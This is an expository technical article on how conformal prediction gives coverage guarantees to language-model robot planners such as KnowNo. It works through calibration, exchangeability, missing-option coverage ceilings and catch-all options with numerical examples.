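# How the guarantees of conformal language-model planners depend on the generated options and on the calibration labels

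## How a conformal planner turns a list of options into a guarantee

A conformal planner uses a large language model to propose actions, usually for a robot, and a statistical method called conformal prediction to determine whether to act at once or ask a person first. Conformal prediction is older than these planners and works with any predictive model. It uses the model's scores and a collection of examples with known answers to produce a set of possible answers for each new case. The set contains the correct answer with a probability that the user chooses in advance, such as 90%. In a planner, the possible answers are actions. The planner keeps every action whose score passes a threshold, acts if exactly one is left, and asks for help otherwise.

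Language models became attractive as robot planners because they can turn an ordinary instruction into a sequence of steps. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) trace the development of these planners from SayCan to Inner Monologue. SayCan combined a language model's scores with learned estimates of what the robot could do at that moment, and Inner Monologue fed observations from the environment back into the plan. SayCan did not ask the user to clarify an instruction. Inner Monologue did, but only with extensive hand-written prompting, and neither system let its owner set in advance how often the robot would get a task right. This is a serious gap because language models produce wrong plans with high confidence and people give ambiguous instructions.

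In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren, Dixit and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind introduced a planner named KnowNo to close it. They were the first to apply conformal prediction to planning with language models, and later systems have kept the core of the design. *CoFineLLM* (2025) builds its prediction sets by the same procedure, and *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses the same threshold formula but scores options with a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text.

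### From an instruction to a question

In the KnowNo paper's running example, a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on a kitchen counter near a microwave and some waste bins, and the user asks the robot to place "the bowl" in the microwave.

KnowNo first assembles a text. It contains the objects in view, which an object detector can supply, the instruction, and a few examples of plausible options from other scenarios. From this text the language model writes four candidate options that differ in meaning and not merely in wording. The software then appends a fifth choice, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order, because a model may favour some letters over others whatever they stand for. (GPT-3.5, one of the models that Ren and colleagues tried, leaned towards D and E.)

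In a second query, KnowNo gives the model the five lettered choices and asks for the single letter of the correct one. It records the probability that the model assigns to each of the letters A to E as the next token, the unit of text that a language model predicts. It treats these five probabilities as the model's confidence in the choices, rather than simply acting on the model's answer.

The planner scores each option by its letter because a language model's probability for a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its parts. That product tends to shrink as the sentence grows, so a long option would score lower than a short one regardless of merit. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences instead, the robot kept more options and asked for help more often.

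For the bowls, Ren and colleagues give these confidences in the conference version of the paper:

| Candidate option | Confidence | Passes the cut-off of 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Put plastic bowl in microwave | 0.44 | yes |
| Put metal bowl in microwave | 0.41 | yes |
| Put plastic bowl in recycling bin | 0.08 | no |
| Put metal bowl in landfill bin | 0.03 | no |

The four confidences add up to 0.96, which leaves 0.04 for the fifth option if all five sum to one. Two options pass the cut-off, so the robot asks the user whether to choose the plastic bowl or the metal one. The user chooses plastic, and a low-level controller converts the chosen sentence into arm movements. A planner that always took the top-scoring option would also have picked the plastic bowl, by a margin of 0.03, but its owner would not have known how often such a small margin leads to the wrong bowl.

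The robot has no instrument that can verify which bowl the user has in mind. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) therefore presents KnowNo as a way to bound the risk of failure without verifying individual actions. The designers measure the model's scores on instructions whose correct actions they know, and use those scores to set the cut-off.

### Split conformal prediction

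Before deployment, the designers build a calibration set. They collect N scenarios of the kind the robot will meet, run the language model on each to get the options and the five confidences, and have a person mark the correct option. In one scenario, an apple and a dirty sponge lie on the counter, and the user wants the robot to dispose of "it" because it is rotten. The model gives 0.56 to putting the apple in the compost bin, 0.20 to putting the sponge in the landfill bin, and less to each of the other three options. The first option is correct. Calibration uses only the confidence in that option and converts it into a nonconformity score of 1 − 0.56 = 0.44.

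In general, write x for the text including the options, y for a letter, and f(x)_y for the model's confidence in that letter. The nonconformity score of a labelled scenario is

s = 1 − f(x)_y

where y is the correct letter. The score is high when the model gave little confidence to the option that the person marked. The designers choose an error level ε, the share of scenarios in which they will tolerate a miss (many papers write α). They sort the N scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank

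k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets stand for rounding up. This score is the threshold q̂. In a new scenario the prediction set is

C(x) = { y : f(x)_y ≥ 1 − q̂ }

which is every letter whose nonconformity score would be no higher than q̂. In the bowl example the cut-off 1 − q̂ is 0.21, so q̂ is 0.79. For a new scenario x with correct letter y, the coverage guarantee is

P( y ∈ C(x) ) ≥ 1 − ε.

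The procedure is called split conformal prediction because it uses separate data to build the scorer and to set the threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe it as the most widely used form of conformal prediction. They also show that average coverage is at most 1 − ε + 1/(N + 1) if no scores are tied, so with several hundred calibration scenarios it is very close to the target.

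### Nineteen scenarios and a twentieth

For example, suppose the designers have 19 calibration scenarios and choose ε = 0.1. Then k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, so q̂ is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores, and exactly one scenario has a higher score. If q̂ is 0.79, as with the bowls, the model gave the correct option in that scenario a confidence below 0.21.

Now a twentieth scenario arrives. Imagine that someone has already labelled it, so that it too has a nonconformity score, and line up all 20 scores from smallest to largest. If nothing sets the new scenario apart from the 19 old ones except that it came last, its score is equally likely to occupy any of the 20 places. The prediction set contains the correct option exactly when the new score is no higher than q̂, and that happens when it lands in one of the first 18 places. The probability is 18/20, or 0.9. (Ties can only raise it.)

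The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new scenario along with the calibration scenarios. With 20 calibration scenarios, a threshold at the 18th score (90% of 20) would give a coverage of only 18/21, about 86%. The formula selects the 19th score instead, which gives 19/21, just over 90%. With fewer than nine calibration scenarios and ε = 0.1, k is larger than N and no observed score is high enough. The planner then keeps every option, so KnowNo keeps all five letters and asks for help every time.

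The argument depends on exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random quantities as exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a finite pool are also exchangeable but not independent, so exchangeability is a weaker requirement than independent sampling from a single distribution.

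The coverage guarantee comes from the calibration data and holds whatever the quality of the language model, but the planner's usefulness depends on the model. If a poor model often gives the correct option little confidence, q̂ goes up, the cut-off goes down, and the sets become larger. If the confidences were pure noise, the sets would still be valid, but they would be useless, because they would be random selections of letters just large enough to include the correct one as often as the user demanded.

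Exchangeability can fail if the designers calibrate a robot in an office kitchen and then sell it to households, because the new scenarios come from a different distribution and the 20 places in the line are no longer equally likely. It can also fail, less obviously, if the designers adjust the prompt until the model does well on the calibration scenarios. The calibration scores then tend to be lower than new ones, so q̂ is too low and the sets miss the correct option more often than ε allows. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the simplest safeguard is to build the scoring function from data independent of both the calibration set and the new case. In KnowNo the prompts are part of that function, so a scenario used as an example in a prompt should not also be used for calibration. Exchangeability is also less plausible when decisions follow one another, as Lin and colleagues note,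 and plans of several steps need a modified construction.

### What the probability averages over

One of the averages in the guarantee is over scenarios, so coverage can fall below the guaranteed rate for some kinds of scenario. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example with two groups of people, one making up 90% of the population and the other 10%. If the prediction sets always contain the right answer for the large group and never for the small one, their coverage is 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee.

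In KnowNo's kitchen experiment, Ren and colleagues drew instructions uniformly from seven types, so each type made up about 14.3% of the scenarios. One type consisted of potentially unsafe requests, such as placing a bowl on the stove when one of the bowls is plastic. The error level was 15%, so a robot that failed on every unsafe request and on almost nothing else would have met its target. The guarantee does not exclude this outcome, although the calculation does not describe how KnowNo behaved. Conditional coverage, a guarantee that holds for each individual scenario, is impossible in full generality. Designers who worry about one recognisable type of request can calibrate on that type separately, but they must collect and label enough examples of it.

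The other average runs over the calibration sets that the designers might have drawn. Once they have fixed a threshold, the coverage over all future scenarios is a fixed number that depends on which set they drew. For scores without ties, Angelopoulos and Bates give its distribution as a Beta distribution (a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters N + 1 − l and l, where l is (N + 1)ε rounded down. For 19 calibration scenarios and ε = 0.1, this is Beta(18, 2). Its mean is the target of 0.9, but about 42% of calibration sets lead to a coverage below 0.9, and about 8% to a coverage below 0.8. Someone who calibrates once and then uses the robot for years keeps the coverage that came with that one set. With 1,000 calibration scenarios, coverage typically falls between 0.88 and 0.92.

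Ren and colleagues deal with this by calibrating at a stricter error level than the one they promise. With N = 400 scenarios, they choose the stricter level, ε̂, so that coverage reaches at least 1 − ε for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. The remaining 1% is a second tolerance, δ. To promise an error level of 0.15 in this form, they must calibrate at about 0.11. The resulting guarantee applies to the threshold the robot actually uses, whereas the plain guarantee strictly requires a fresh calibration set before each new scenario. With 19 scenarios, calibrating at a nominal error level of 0.1 would ensure coverage of only about 0.70 for 99% of calibration sets.

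### From coverage to a completed task

The guarantee so far covers a set of option letters, but the user wants a task completed, such as putting a bowl in a microwave. Ren and colleagues connect the two for single-step plans in their Proposition 1. Suppose the planner builds its prediction sets at coverage level 1 − ε and asks for help whenever a set does not contain exactly one option. Then, with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the robot completes at least a fraction 1 − ε of new tasks from the same distribution.

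If the set contains only the correct option, the robot carries it out. If the set also contains other options, the person picks the correct one. The task can therefore fail only when the correct option is missing from the set, and calibration limits how often that happens.

When the set contains no correct option, the robot may ask for help, and the person will find nothing correct to choose and halt it. But if the set contains a single wrong option, the robot carries out that action without asking. The proposition counts both outcomes as uncompleted tasks and limits their combined probability. It gives no separate, lower limit for the silent errors, although running a microwave with a metal bowl inside is more dangerous to the person in the kitchen than a halted robot.

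The completion rate also includes the person's own work, so a robot that always presented all five choices would easily satisfy the first part of the proposition. Ren and colleagues therefore add that if the model's confidences equal the true conditional probabilities, the prediction sets are on average the smallest that achieve the chosen rate. This claim is more fragile than coverage because it depends on the model. A small average set also doesn't guarantee that the robot will rarely ask for help, since sets of two and sets of five trigger the same request. Ren and colleagues leave directly reducing the number of requests to future work.

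Getting from coverage to task completion requires three assumptions unrelated to exchangeability. The first is that the person answers faithfully. The project page of *Robots That Ask For Help* makes the task guarantee conditional on a human "truthfully providing help", and Ren and colleagues assume such a person in their experiments. If a user in a hurry wrongly answers "metal", the guarantee fails even though the set contained the right option. A badly phrased question would presumably have the same effect, because in practice the software (in some set-ups the language model itself) rewrites the set as a question in everyday language.

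The text also has to describe the scene correctly. In an experiment with toy food, the object detector often confused dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so Ren and colleagues kept such items out of the same scenario. This helped keep the assumption true, but it also means the guarantee applies only to tables without those combinations, since the probability refers to the scenarios the designers sampled from.

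Finally, the robot has to carry out the action. The kitchen robot's low-level controller succeeded about 86% of the time. If its failures are independent of the planner's, a planner that selects the right action in 85% of scenarios completes about 73% of tasks. More calibration scenarios of the same kind would not fix any of this. Ren and colleagues suggest including the uncertainty of perception and control in the calibration, and modelling human error as well.

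### Scenario, list and label

Each entry in KnowNo's calibration set contains a scenario with its objects and instruction, the options the language model generated for it, and the letter a person marked as correct. Ren and colleagues call the scenario text and the options together the "augmented context". The model writes the options first, and the person then chooses the label with those options in view. Labelling 400 single-step scenarios took about an hour and a half, or less than 14 seconds each.

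A label such as "B" therefore has meaning only within its list. If the generator runs again on the apple and the sponge, B may be a different action, or the compost bin may not appear at all. This randomness doesn't invalidate the guarantee as long as the same generator, with the same prompts, produces the lists in calibration and in use, because the variation between lists is then part of what differs from one draw to the next. The guaranteed probability is over scenarios together with their generated options and their labels, and the threshold can only remove options from the list, not add them.

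Whether the guarantee is useful to the person in the kitchen therefore depends on two conditions that the formula does not ensure. One is that the list contains an acceptable option, meaning any action that the labelling rule counts as right. Ren and colleagues assume this in their basic result, which takes exactly one candidate plan to be correct. If the model had written four ways of handling the metal bowl, no value of q̂ could have brought the plastic bowl into the set. At most, the fifth choice, which names no action, would have passed.

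The other condition is that the label means what the user thinks it means. A person who labels the bowl scenario might mark the plastic bowl because the speaker had that bowl in mind, or because metal does not belong in a microwave. The letter and the calculation are the same in both cases, but if a user wants the metal bowl heated, the two reasons call for different actions.

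## What the guarantee is worth when no acceptable option was generated

If the user wants the plastic bowl heated and the list of generated options leaves that bowl out, no threshold can add it. The missing-option rate, m, is the share of scenarios in which no generated option is acceptable, so coverage can be at most 1 − m.

A catch-all choice such as KnowNo's "an option not listed here" changes how coverage relates to m, because it can count as the right label when no listed action does. Without such a choice, the relation is simple.

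### The coverage ceiling

Let L be the event that at least one candidate option is acceptable, so that P(L) = 1 − m. A threshold can only remove options, so if the list contains nothing acceptable, the prediction set doesn't either, and the probability of coverage is 0. Averaging over scenarios with and without an acceptable option gives

P(covered) = (1 − m) × P(covered | L) + m × 0 = (1 − m) × P(covered | L).

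The factor P(covered | L) cannot exceed 1, so coverage cannot exceed 1 − m, the coverage ceiling. A planner reaches this ceiling if it keeps every option on every list. The derivation does not use the score, the calibration set or exchangeability, so more calibration data and better confidences do not change the ceiling. Designers can raise it only by generating better lists or by counting more actions as acceptable.

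Written for failures, the same relation is

P(not covered) = m + (1 − m) × P(not covered | L).

*MiRD* (2026), a method for open-ended question answering, splits the risk of error into the risk that a limited number of samples contains no acceptable answer and the risk that the selection step removes every acceptable answer when there were some. The same split applies to a planner with error level ε. If no acceptable option is generated in a fraction m of scenarios, the threshold may remove every acceptable option in at most a fraction (ε − m)/(1 − m) of the remaining scenarios. With ε = 0.15 and m = 0.12, this is 0.03/0.88, or about 3.4%. If m is larger than ε, no threshold can meet the target.

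### Dropping or keeping 48 scenarios out of 400

Suppose the designers of a household robot collect 400 calibration scenarios, have the model list actions for each, and find that 48 of the lists contain no acceptable option. They then estimate m as 0.12. These 48 scenarios have no nonconformity score because they have no acceptable option to label.

The designers can drop the 48 and calibrate on the remaining 352, or keep all 400 and give each of the 48 the worst possible score, infinity, which puts them last when the scores are sorted. The table compares the two treatments at two error levels, assuming that the true missing-option rate is also 0.12.

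| Treatment | Error level ε | Rank of the threshold | Coverage when an acceptable option is listed | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the 48 | 0.15 | 301 of 352 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Keep the 48 | 0.15 | 341 of 400 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Drop the 48 | 0.10 | 318 of 352 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Keep the 48 | 0.10 | 361 of 400 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

If the designers drop the 48 scenarios with no acceptable option and calibrate on the other 352, the threshold at ε = 0.15 is the score at rank ⌈353 × 0.85⌉ = 301. The guarantee of 0.85 then applies only to scenarios in which the list contains an acceptable option. Over all scenarios it amounts to 0.85 × 0.88, or about 0.75. A robot with an advertised error level of 15% would therefore end up without an acceptable option in about 25% of scenarios, 12% because the list never contained one and 13% because the threshold removed it.

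If they keep the 48 scenarios with no acceptable option, the rank is ⌈401 × 0.85⌉ = 341. There are 352 usable scores, so the 341st is finite, with only 11 usable scores above it, and the overall guarantee of 0.85 is valid. However, the cut-off on the model's confidence is lower, so the planner keeps more options and asks for help more often. It has to succeed more often on the scenarios with an acceptable option to make up for those without one.

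Dropping scenarios with no acceptable option does no harm if the designers raise their coverage target to compensate. To cover 85% of all scenarios, they need to cover 0.85/0.88, or 96.6%, of those with an acceptable option. The rank for that level is ⌈353 × 0.966⌉ = 341, which gives the same score as before. It is a mistake to quote the coverage figure for the 352 remaining scenarios as if it held for all scenarios. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, proves the guarantee for the drop treatment as a probability conditional on the right answer being among the samples.

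Researchers can miss this mistake if they also remove the scenarios without an acceptable option from their test data, because they will then measure a coverage of about 0.85. In use, nobody can filter the scenarios in advance, so new scenarios are not exchangeable with the filtered calibration set and the guarantee no longer applies.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SConU* for keeping questions with no correct sampled answer in the calibration set. They say that removing these questions would imply that every new question has a correct sampled answer, which is unrealistic. They add that filtering removes the questions on which the model is most uncertain, so the calibration set represents fewer of the questions that users will ask.

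### Why the conformal theorem still holds

The last row of the table appears to contradict the theorem. At ε = 0.10 the rank is ⌈401 × 0.9⌉ = 361, but only 352 scores are usable. The 361st score is infinite, so the planner keeps every option on every list, and coverage is still only about 0.88. The theorem guarantees 0.90 for any score if the scenarios are exchangeable, and the 400 scenarios and the new one are.

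The theorem bounds the probability that the new scenario's score is no higher than the threshold. When the threshold is finite, this is the same event as coverage, because a score at or below the threshold belongs to an acceptable option that the planner keeps. The two events differ when the threshold is infinite, because every score then passes, including the infinite score of a scenario with no acceptable option on its list. The probability of passing is then 1, which satisfies the theorem, but coverage is only 1 − m, where m is the probability that a scenario's list has no acceptable option.

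Suppose that 401 scenarios, counting the new one, are lined up by score as before, and that the 48 with no acceptable option occupy the last 48 places. At ε = 0.15, the new scenario has coverage if it lands in one of the first 341 places, which has probability 341/401 = 0.85. At ε = 0.10, the threshold is at place 361, but only the first 353 places belong to scenarios with an acceptable option, so the probability of coverage is 353/401 = 0.88. In general, if T of the N + 1 scenarios have no acceptable option and k is the rank of the threshold, the probability of coverage is the smaller of k and N + 1 − T, divided by N + 1.

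*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) keeps questions without an acceptable sampled answer and gives them an infinite score. The validity proof in its appendix treats "the score passes" and "the set contains an acceptable answer" as equivalent, which is true only if the threshold is finite. The main text supplies this missing condition by restricting the guarantee to error levels above a minimum that depends on how often the samples contain no acceptable answer.

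An infinite threshold filters out no options. If the planner's lists always hold four different actions, the robot asks for help every time, which makes the problem easy to notice. In 12% of the cases, the person finds nothing suitable among the choices. If the software merges duplicate options, a list sometimes ends up with only one. The prediction set then also has one option, so the robot acts without asking and the problem is harder to notice.

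### Methods that assume a valid answer

Several methods for question answering assume, as KnowNo's basic result does, that a correct answer is among the candidates. *ConU* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) samples multiple answers to each question and calibrates a threshold on a measure of how much the samples agree. It requires every calibration question to have at least one correct sampled answer, and explicitly assumes the same of test questions. Under that assumption, m is zero and the ceiling is 1. The proof is sound, but its coverage guarantee holds only for questions that the model can answer correctly within the given number of samples.

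When the samples do not include the reference answer, *COPU* (2025) adds it to the candidates so that the size of the prediction set can be used to measure the model's uncertainty. This is possible on a benchmark with known answers, but a robot cannot do it because it does not know which action is missing from its list.

Inserting the missing actions only during calibration, when a person is there to write them, can lower coverage in use below the target. In the example with 400 scenarios, it would make the 48 infinite scores finite. If the model gave the inserted actions very low confidence, the threshold at ε = 0.15 would stay at the 341st of the 352 original scores and overall coverage would be 0.85. But a model may give high confidence to a sensible action that it failed to write itself. If all 48 inserted actions scored better than the other 352, the threshold would fall to the 293rd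 of the original scores, and coverage in use would be about 0.73. Designers could not detect this drop from the calibration data, because every scenario in them would have a labelled option.

In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) name four works that assume every finite sample contains a valid answer: *ConU*, *COPU*, a 2024 workshop paper by Kaur and colleagues, and *Sample then Identify*, a framework for models that process images as well as text. In *SConU*, Wang and colleagues attribute the same assumption to a method by Su and colleagues for models that reveal only their text output. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) avoids the assumption by calibrating a rule for when to stop sampling.

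### The minimum achievable risk

For a fixed sampling budget of K answers per question, Li and colleagues define the minimum achievable risk as the probability that none of the K answers is acceptable. This is the missing-option rate of a list made of K samples. Any prediction set is a subset of those samples, so no rule for building the set can have a lower failure rate. Their estimate from n calibration questions is

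ε_min = (number of questions with no acceptable sampled answer) / (n + 1).

With 48 such questions out of 400, the minimum error level is 48/401, or 0.1197. Wang and colleagues had already used the formula in *SConU*, in an experiment on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They computed the minimum for each subject with LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and set the error level to the largest, 0.28. Even though the questions listed the possible answers, the samples for the worst subject often failed to include the right one. Zhiyuan Wang co-wrote *ConU*, *SConU* and the paper by Li and colleagues, and so helped to remove an assumption that Wang had earlier made.

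To choose a threshold, Li and colleagues keep every sampled answer whose confidence is at least 1 − λ. As λ grows, the sets grow. Let F(λ) be the share of calibration questions whose set contains no acceptable answer. The rule picks the smallest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × F(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

The term 1/(n + 1) counts the new question as a failure, since its outcome is unknown. With n = 400 and ε = 0.15, the left side stays within the limit as long as at most 59 calibration questions fail. At least 341 must then succeed, which matches the rank obtained by giving the 48 an infinite score, so the two procedures are equivalent.

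Li and colleagues state their coverage theorem for every ε at or above ε_min, but no λ satisfies the rule when ε is only slightly above their estimate of ε_min. Even if the planner keeps every generated option, 48 of the 400 calibration questions fail, so the left side of the rule cannot go below 48/401 + 1/401 = 49/401, or 0.1222. An error level of 0.12 is therefore too low for the rule, although it is above the estimate of 0.1197. The discrepancy arises because the text sets the unknown outcome of the new question to its upper bound of 1, which would give 49/401, but the printed formula leaves it at 0. Designers should use the larger number. The gap is always 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration questions, so it is negligible with 2,000 questions but 5 percentage points with 19.

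Sampling error matters more than this. If 48 of 400 lists have no acceptable option, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.09 to 0.16, so designers who want ε = 0.15 cannot be sure that their target is feasible. Suppose the true rate is 0.15 and they choose ε = 0.14. No threshold can reach 0.86 coverage, but about 27% of calibration sets of 400 would contain 55 or fewer lists with no acceptable option, and for those sets the rule would still return a threshold. It is safer to compare ε with the upper end of the interval than with the estimate.

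### What the question-answering experiments found

All the studies that report how often an acceptable answer is missing, including the one by Li and colleagues, tested question answering rather than robot planning. The same ceiling applies to planners, but its value could be quite different in a kitchen. A counter with two bowls and a microwave allows only a few sensible actions, which should make omissions rarer than in trivia questions. On the other hand, omissions could be more common because a planner like KnowNo generates four options, whereas these experiments drew 20 or 50 answers.

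Li and colleagues used 4,000 questions from each of six datasets, covering conversation, trivia, science, medicine and finance. They ran five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and drew 20 answers per question. A program accepted an answer if its similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. They calibrated on a random half of the questions, tested on the other half, and averaged the results over 100 such splits.

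When the chosen error level was below the minimum achievable risk, coverage typically fell short of the target. Above that minimum, coverage was close to or above the target on all six sets and for all five models. The minimum risk limits the coverage that can be achieved, so the shortfall was predictable without an experiment. The results above the minimum confirm the theorem in favourable conditions, because random splits of one set of questions are exchangeable by design.

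The ceiling was generally higher than the accuracy of the model's single most likely answer, so the samples often contained an acceptable answer when the model's first choice was wrong. This supports having a planner list several options before choosing. The ceiling rose as the researchers sampled more answers, but each additional answer raised it by less. It also depended on the acceptance rule. When Li and colleagues changed the similarity threshold for acceptance to 0.5 or 0.6, the minimum achievable risk changed, although the models and questions stayed the same.

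Li and colleagues tried several versions of the confidence score and found similar coverage but different set sizes. Coverage on the trivia questions also hardly changed when they cut the calibration share from 50% to 10%, leaving about 400 questions.

Azizi measured the ceiling in more detail on 2,104 short-answer questions from six benchmarks. For each question, the model wrote five clarified versions and then answered each version ten times. A program grouped the 50 answers by meaning and checked whether any group matched the reference answer. Azizi calls the presence of such a group "matchability", so the match rate is 1 − m. The table gives the match rates on the test questions for the three main models.

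| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst (ambiguous instructions) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| OpenNQ (search queries) | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| PopQA (facts about named things) | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

Azizi calibrated for 90% coverage and kept unmatched questions in the calibration set, assigning them the highest raw score. In 16 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, measured coverage equalled the match rate to three decimal places. A planner in the same position would be a robot that shows its whole list every time and still fails whenever the list contains no acceptable option. Only two combinations reached the 0.90 target, both on AmbigInst.

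A small prediction set can still be wrong, as in the hardest case, Gemma on SimpleQA. Coverage was 20.7%, so only about a fifth of the sets contained a correct answer. The average set contained 1.66 groups of answers, and every set has at least one, so at least a third of the sets must have had exactly one. Therefore, at least one question in eight ended with a single wrong answer. A planner that acts whenever one option remains would have carried out each of these without asking.

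Sampling more answers helped, but with diminishing returns. Azizi varied the number of answers from 5 to 50 per question, across the same benchmarks and two larger models. In the 26 combinations that started with a match rate below 0.9, the rate rose by 3.0 to 13.8 percentage points. Going from one answer per clarified question to two added 2.2 points on average, but going from eight to ten added only 0.3 points per extra answer.

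Larger models also helped only modestly. With the same number of samples, the match rate over all questions was 61.1% for Qwen3-8B and 66.0% for Qwen3-32B, which has about four times as many parameters. All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the strongest current models would presumably miss fewer answers. But different models tend to miss the same questions. On about four questions in five, any two of the three main models either both produced a matching answer or both failed to, whereas they would have agreed on only about half if they had failed independently. Combining lists from two similar models would therefore add matching answers on fewer questions than their separate match rates suggest.

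Like the minimum achievable risk, the match rate depends on the test for a match. Azizi repeated the grouping and matching of Qwen3-8B's stored answers to the TriviaQA questions with four different sentence-comparison programs, leaving the numerical cut-offs unchanged. The match rates were 75.3%, 78.0%, 93.7% and 100%. The program that produced the 100% rate had merged nearly everything into one group, so that rate did not show that the model had answered every question. A lenient acceptance rule can thus nominally remove the ceiling without benefiting the user.

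Azizi also checked whether the original program had missed any matches. A second language model re-examined 4,118 cases that the program had marked as unmatched and found 168 matches, which raised the match rate by at most 5 percentage points in any combination. A third model confirmed only 73 of the 168. So the low match rates are mostly not due to an overly strict program, although this audit did not check the accepted answers for false matches.

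### Predicting when the list will be good enough

If the ceiling is low for the whole population of questions, it may be higher for a part of it. Azizi trains a classifier to predict, from the wording of a question and before any sampling, whether the samples will include a matching answer. The calibration then uses only the questions that the classifier selects. Let ρ be the share of selected questions for which the answer is missing after all. For a new question that the classifier selects, Azizi proves that

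1 − ε − ρ ≤ P(covered | selected) ≤ 1 − ρ.

The upper bound is the coverage ceiling with ρ in place of m. For the lower bound, calibration within the selected group ensures that a new question's score passes the threshold with probability at least 1 − ε. A score can pass without coverage only if the answer is missing, which happens with probability at most ρ, so coverage is at least 1 − ε − ρ. With ε = 0.10 and ρ = 0.12, coverage in the selected group lies between 0.78 and 0.88. The proof requires the designers to train the classifier on data separate from the calibration set and the new question.

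The lower bound is often pessimistic. With ε = 0.15 and ρ = 0.12 it is only 0.73, whereas keeping the bad scenarios with an infinite score gave 0.85 in the earlier example. The difference arises because Azizi's score divides each question's raw score by a weight that grows with the measured uncertainty, so a question with no matching answer can score lower than one that has a match. An infinite score ranks all questions without a match last, and they cannot pass while the threshold is finite.

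In the experiments, coverage averaged 0.74 in the selected group and 0.65 over all questions, across 78 evaluations with five models and a target of 0.90. Coverage was higher in the selected group because the method identified questions for which the answer was more often present, not because it answered any question better. Azizi left out evaluations in which the classifier was close to chance on the calibration data. That choice uses the calibration labels, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the remaining evaluations.

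A separate audit with labels from the second language model shows the trade-off in using a stricter classifier. The figures are averages over all 30 combinations of five models and six benchmarks.

| Probability required for selection | Share of questions selected | Answer missing among them (ρ) | Ceiling in the group (1 − ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
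| 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

At the strictest setting, the classifier rejected about four in five questions, and the average coverage ceiling for the rest was still below 0.90. A robot with a classifier of this quality would decline most instructions and still could not guarantee 90% coverage on those it accepted. Azizi also tested a form of catch-all option, an abstention label that the method adds after sampling.

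## Adding a catch-all option or using a fixed list of actions

Designers can make the list of options complete by adding a catch-all option that stands for every action the model did not write, as KnowNo does, or by having the model choose from a fixed list of everything the robot can do. Either method formally removes the coverage ceiling. But the catch-all option does so by counting a request for help as a correct answer, and a fixed list works only for instructions that the listed actions can carry out.

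### Covering the catch-all option

Ren and colleagues treat KnowNo's four generated options as representatives of the most probable kinds of output, and the catch-all, "an option not listed here", as covering the rest. If all four generated options are wrong, the catch-all is the correct label, and calibration scores the scenario like any other. If the robot asks for help during deployment and the catch-all is the right choice in the prediction set, the person supplies the missing action.

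In the earlier example, 48 of 400 lists contained no acceptable action. If the designers label these 48 with the catch-all, all 400 scores are finite and a coverage of 0.90 becomes attainable, although only 88% of the lists contain an acceptable action. Let c be the probability that the set keeps an acceptable action when the list has one, and a the probability that it keeps the catch-all when the list has none. With m as the missing-option rate, the guarantee is now

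(1 − m) × c + m × a ≥ 1 − ε.

The first term is the probability that the set contains an acceptable action, and it still cannot exceed 1 − m. The second is the probability that no acceptable action was listed and the set contains the catch-all.

The balance between the two terms depends on how much confidence the model gives the catch-all when no listed action is acceptable. With ε = 0.15, if the model always gives the catch-all very low confidence, the result is the same as with infinite scores, and the set contains an acceptable action 85% of the time. If the model gives the catch-all very high confidence whenever it is the correct answer, the threshold becomes stricter for the other scenarios, as it did with inserted actions. The set then contains an acceptable action 73% of the time, and the catch-all accounts for the remaining 12 points of the 85% guarantee.

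Coverage is 85% in both cases, and so is task completion if the person always helps correctly. In the second case, however, the person has to think of the action in 12% of scenarios, which is more work than choosing between two listed bowls. A model that always wrote four useless options and gave the catch-all high confidence would achieve full coverage, but the person would have to plan every task.

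### When only the catch-all option remains

KnowNo acts if exactly one option remains, but if that option is the catch-all, "an option not listed here", the robot cannot execute it. Ren and colleagues make no exception for this case in their text or pseudocode. In a footnote, they have the person supply a missing action, but the footnote is attached to the help procedure, which a one-option set does not trigger. The description of their released code does not mention the case either.

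This leaves a gap in the argument for task completion, which assumes that the robot fails only when the set omits the correct label. A set containing only the catch-all may be correct, but the robot then has no action to take and doesn't ask for one. The proposition holds again if the robot acts only when a single option remains and that option names an action, and asks a person otherwise. If the threshold wrongly removes an acceptable action and leaves only the catch-all, the person can still name that action, so the task can succeed even though the set omitted the correct label.

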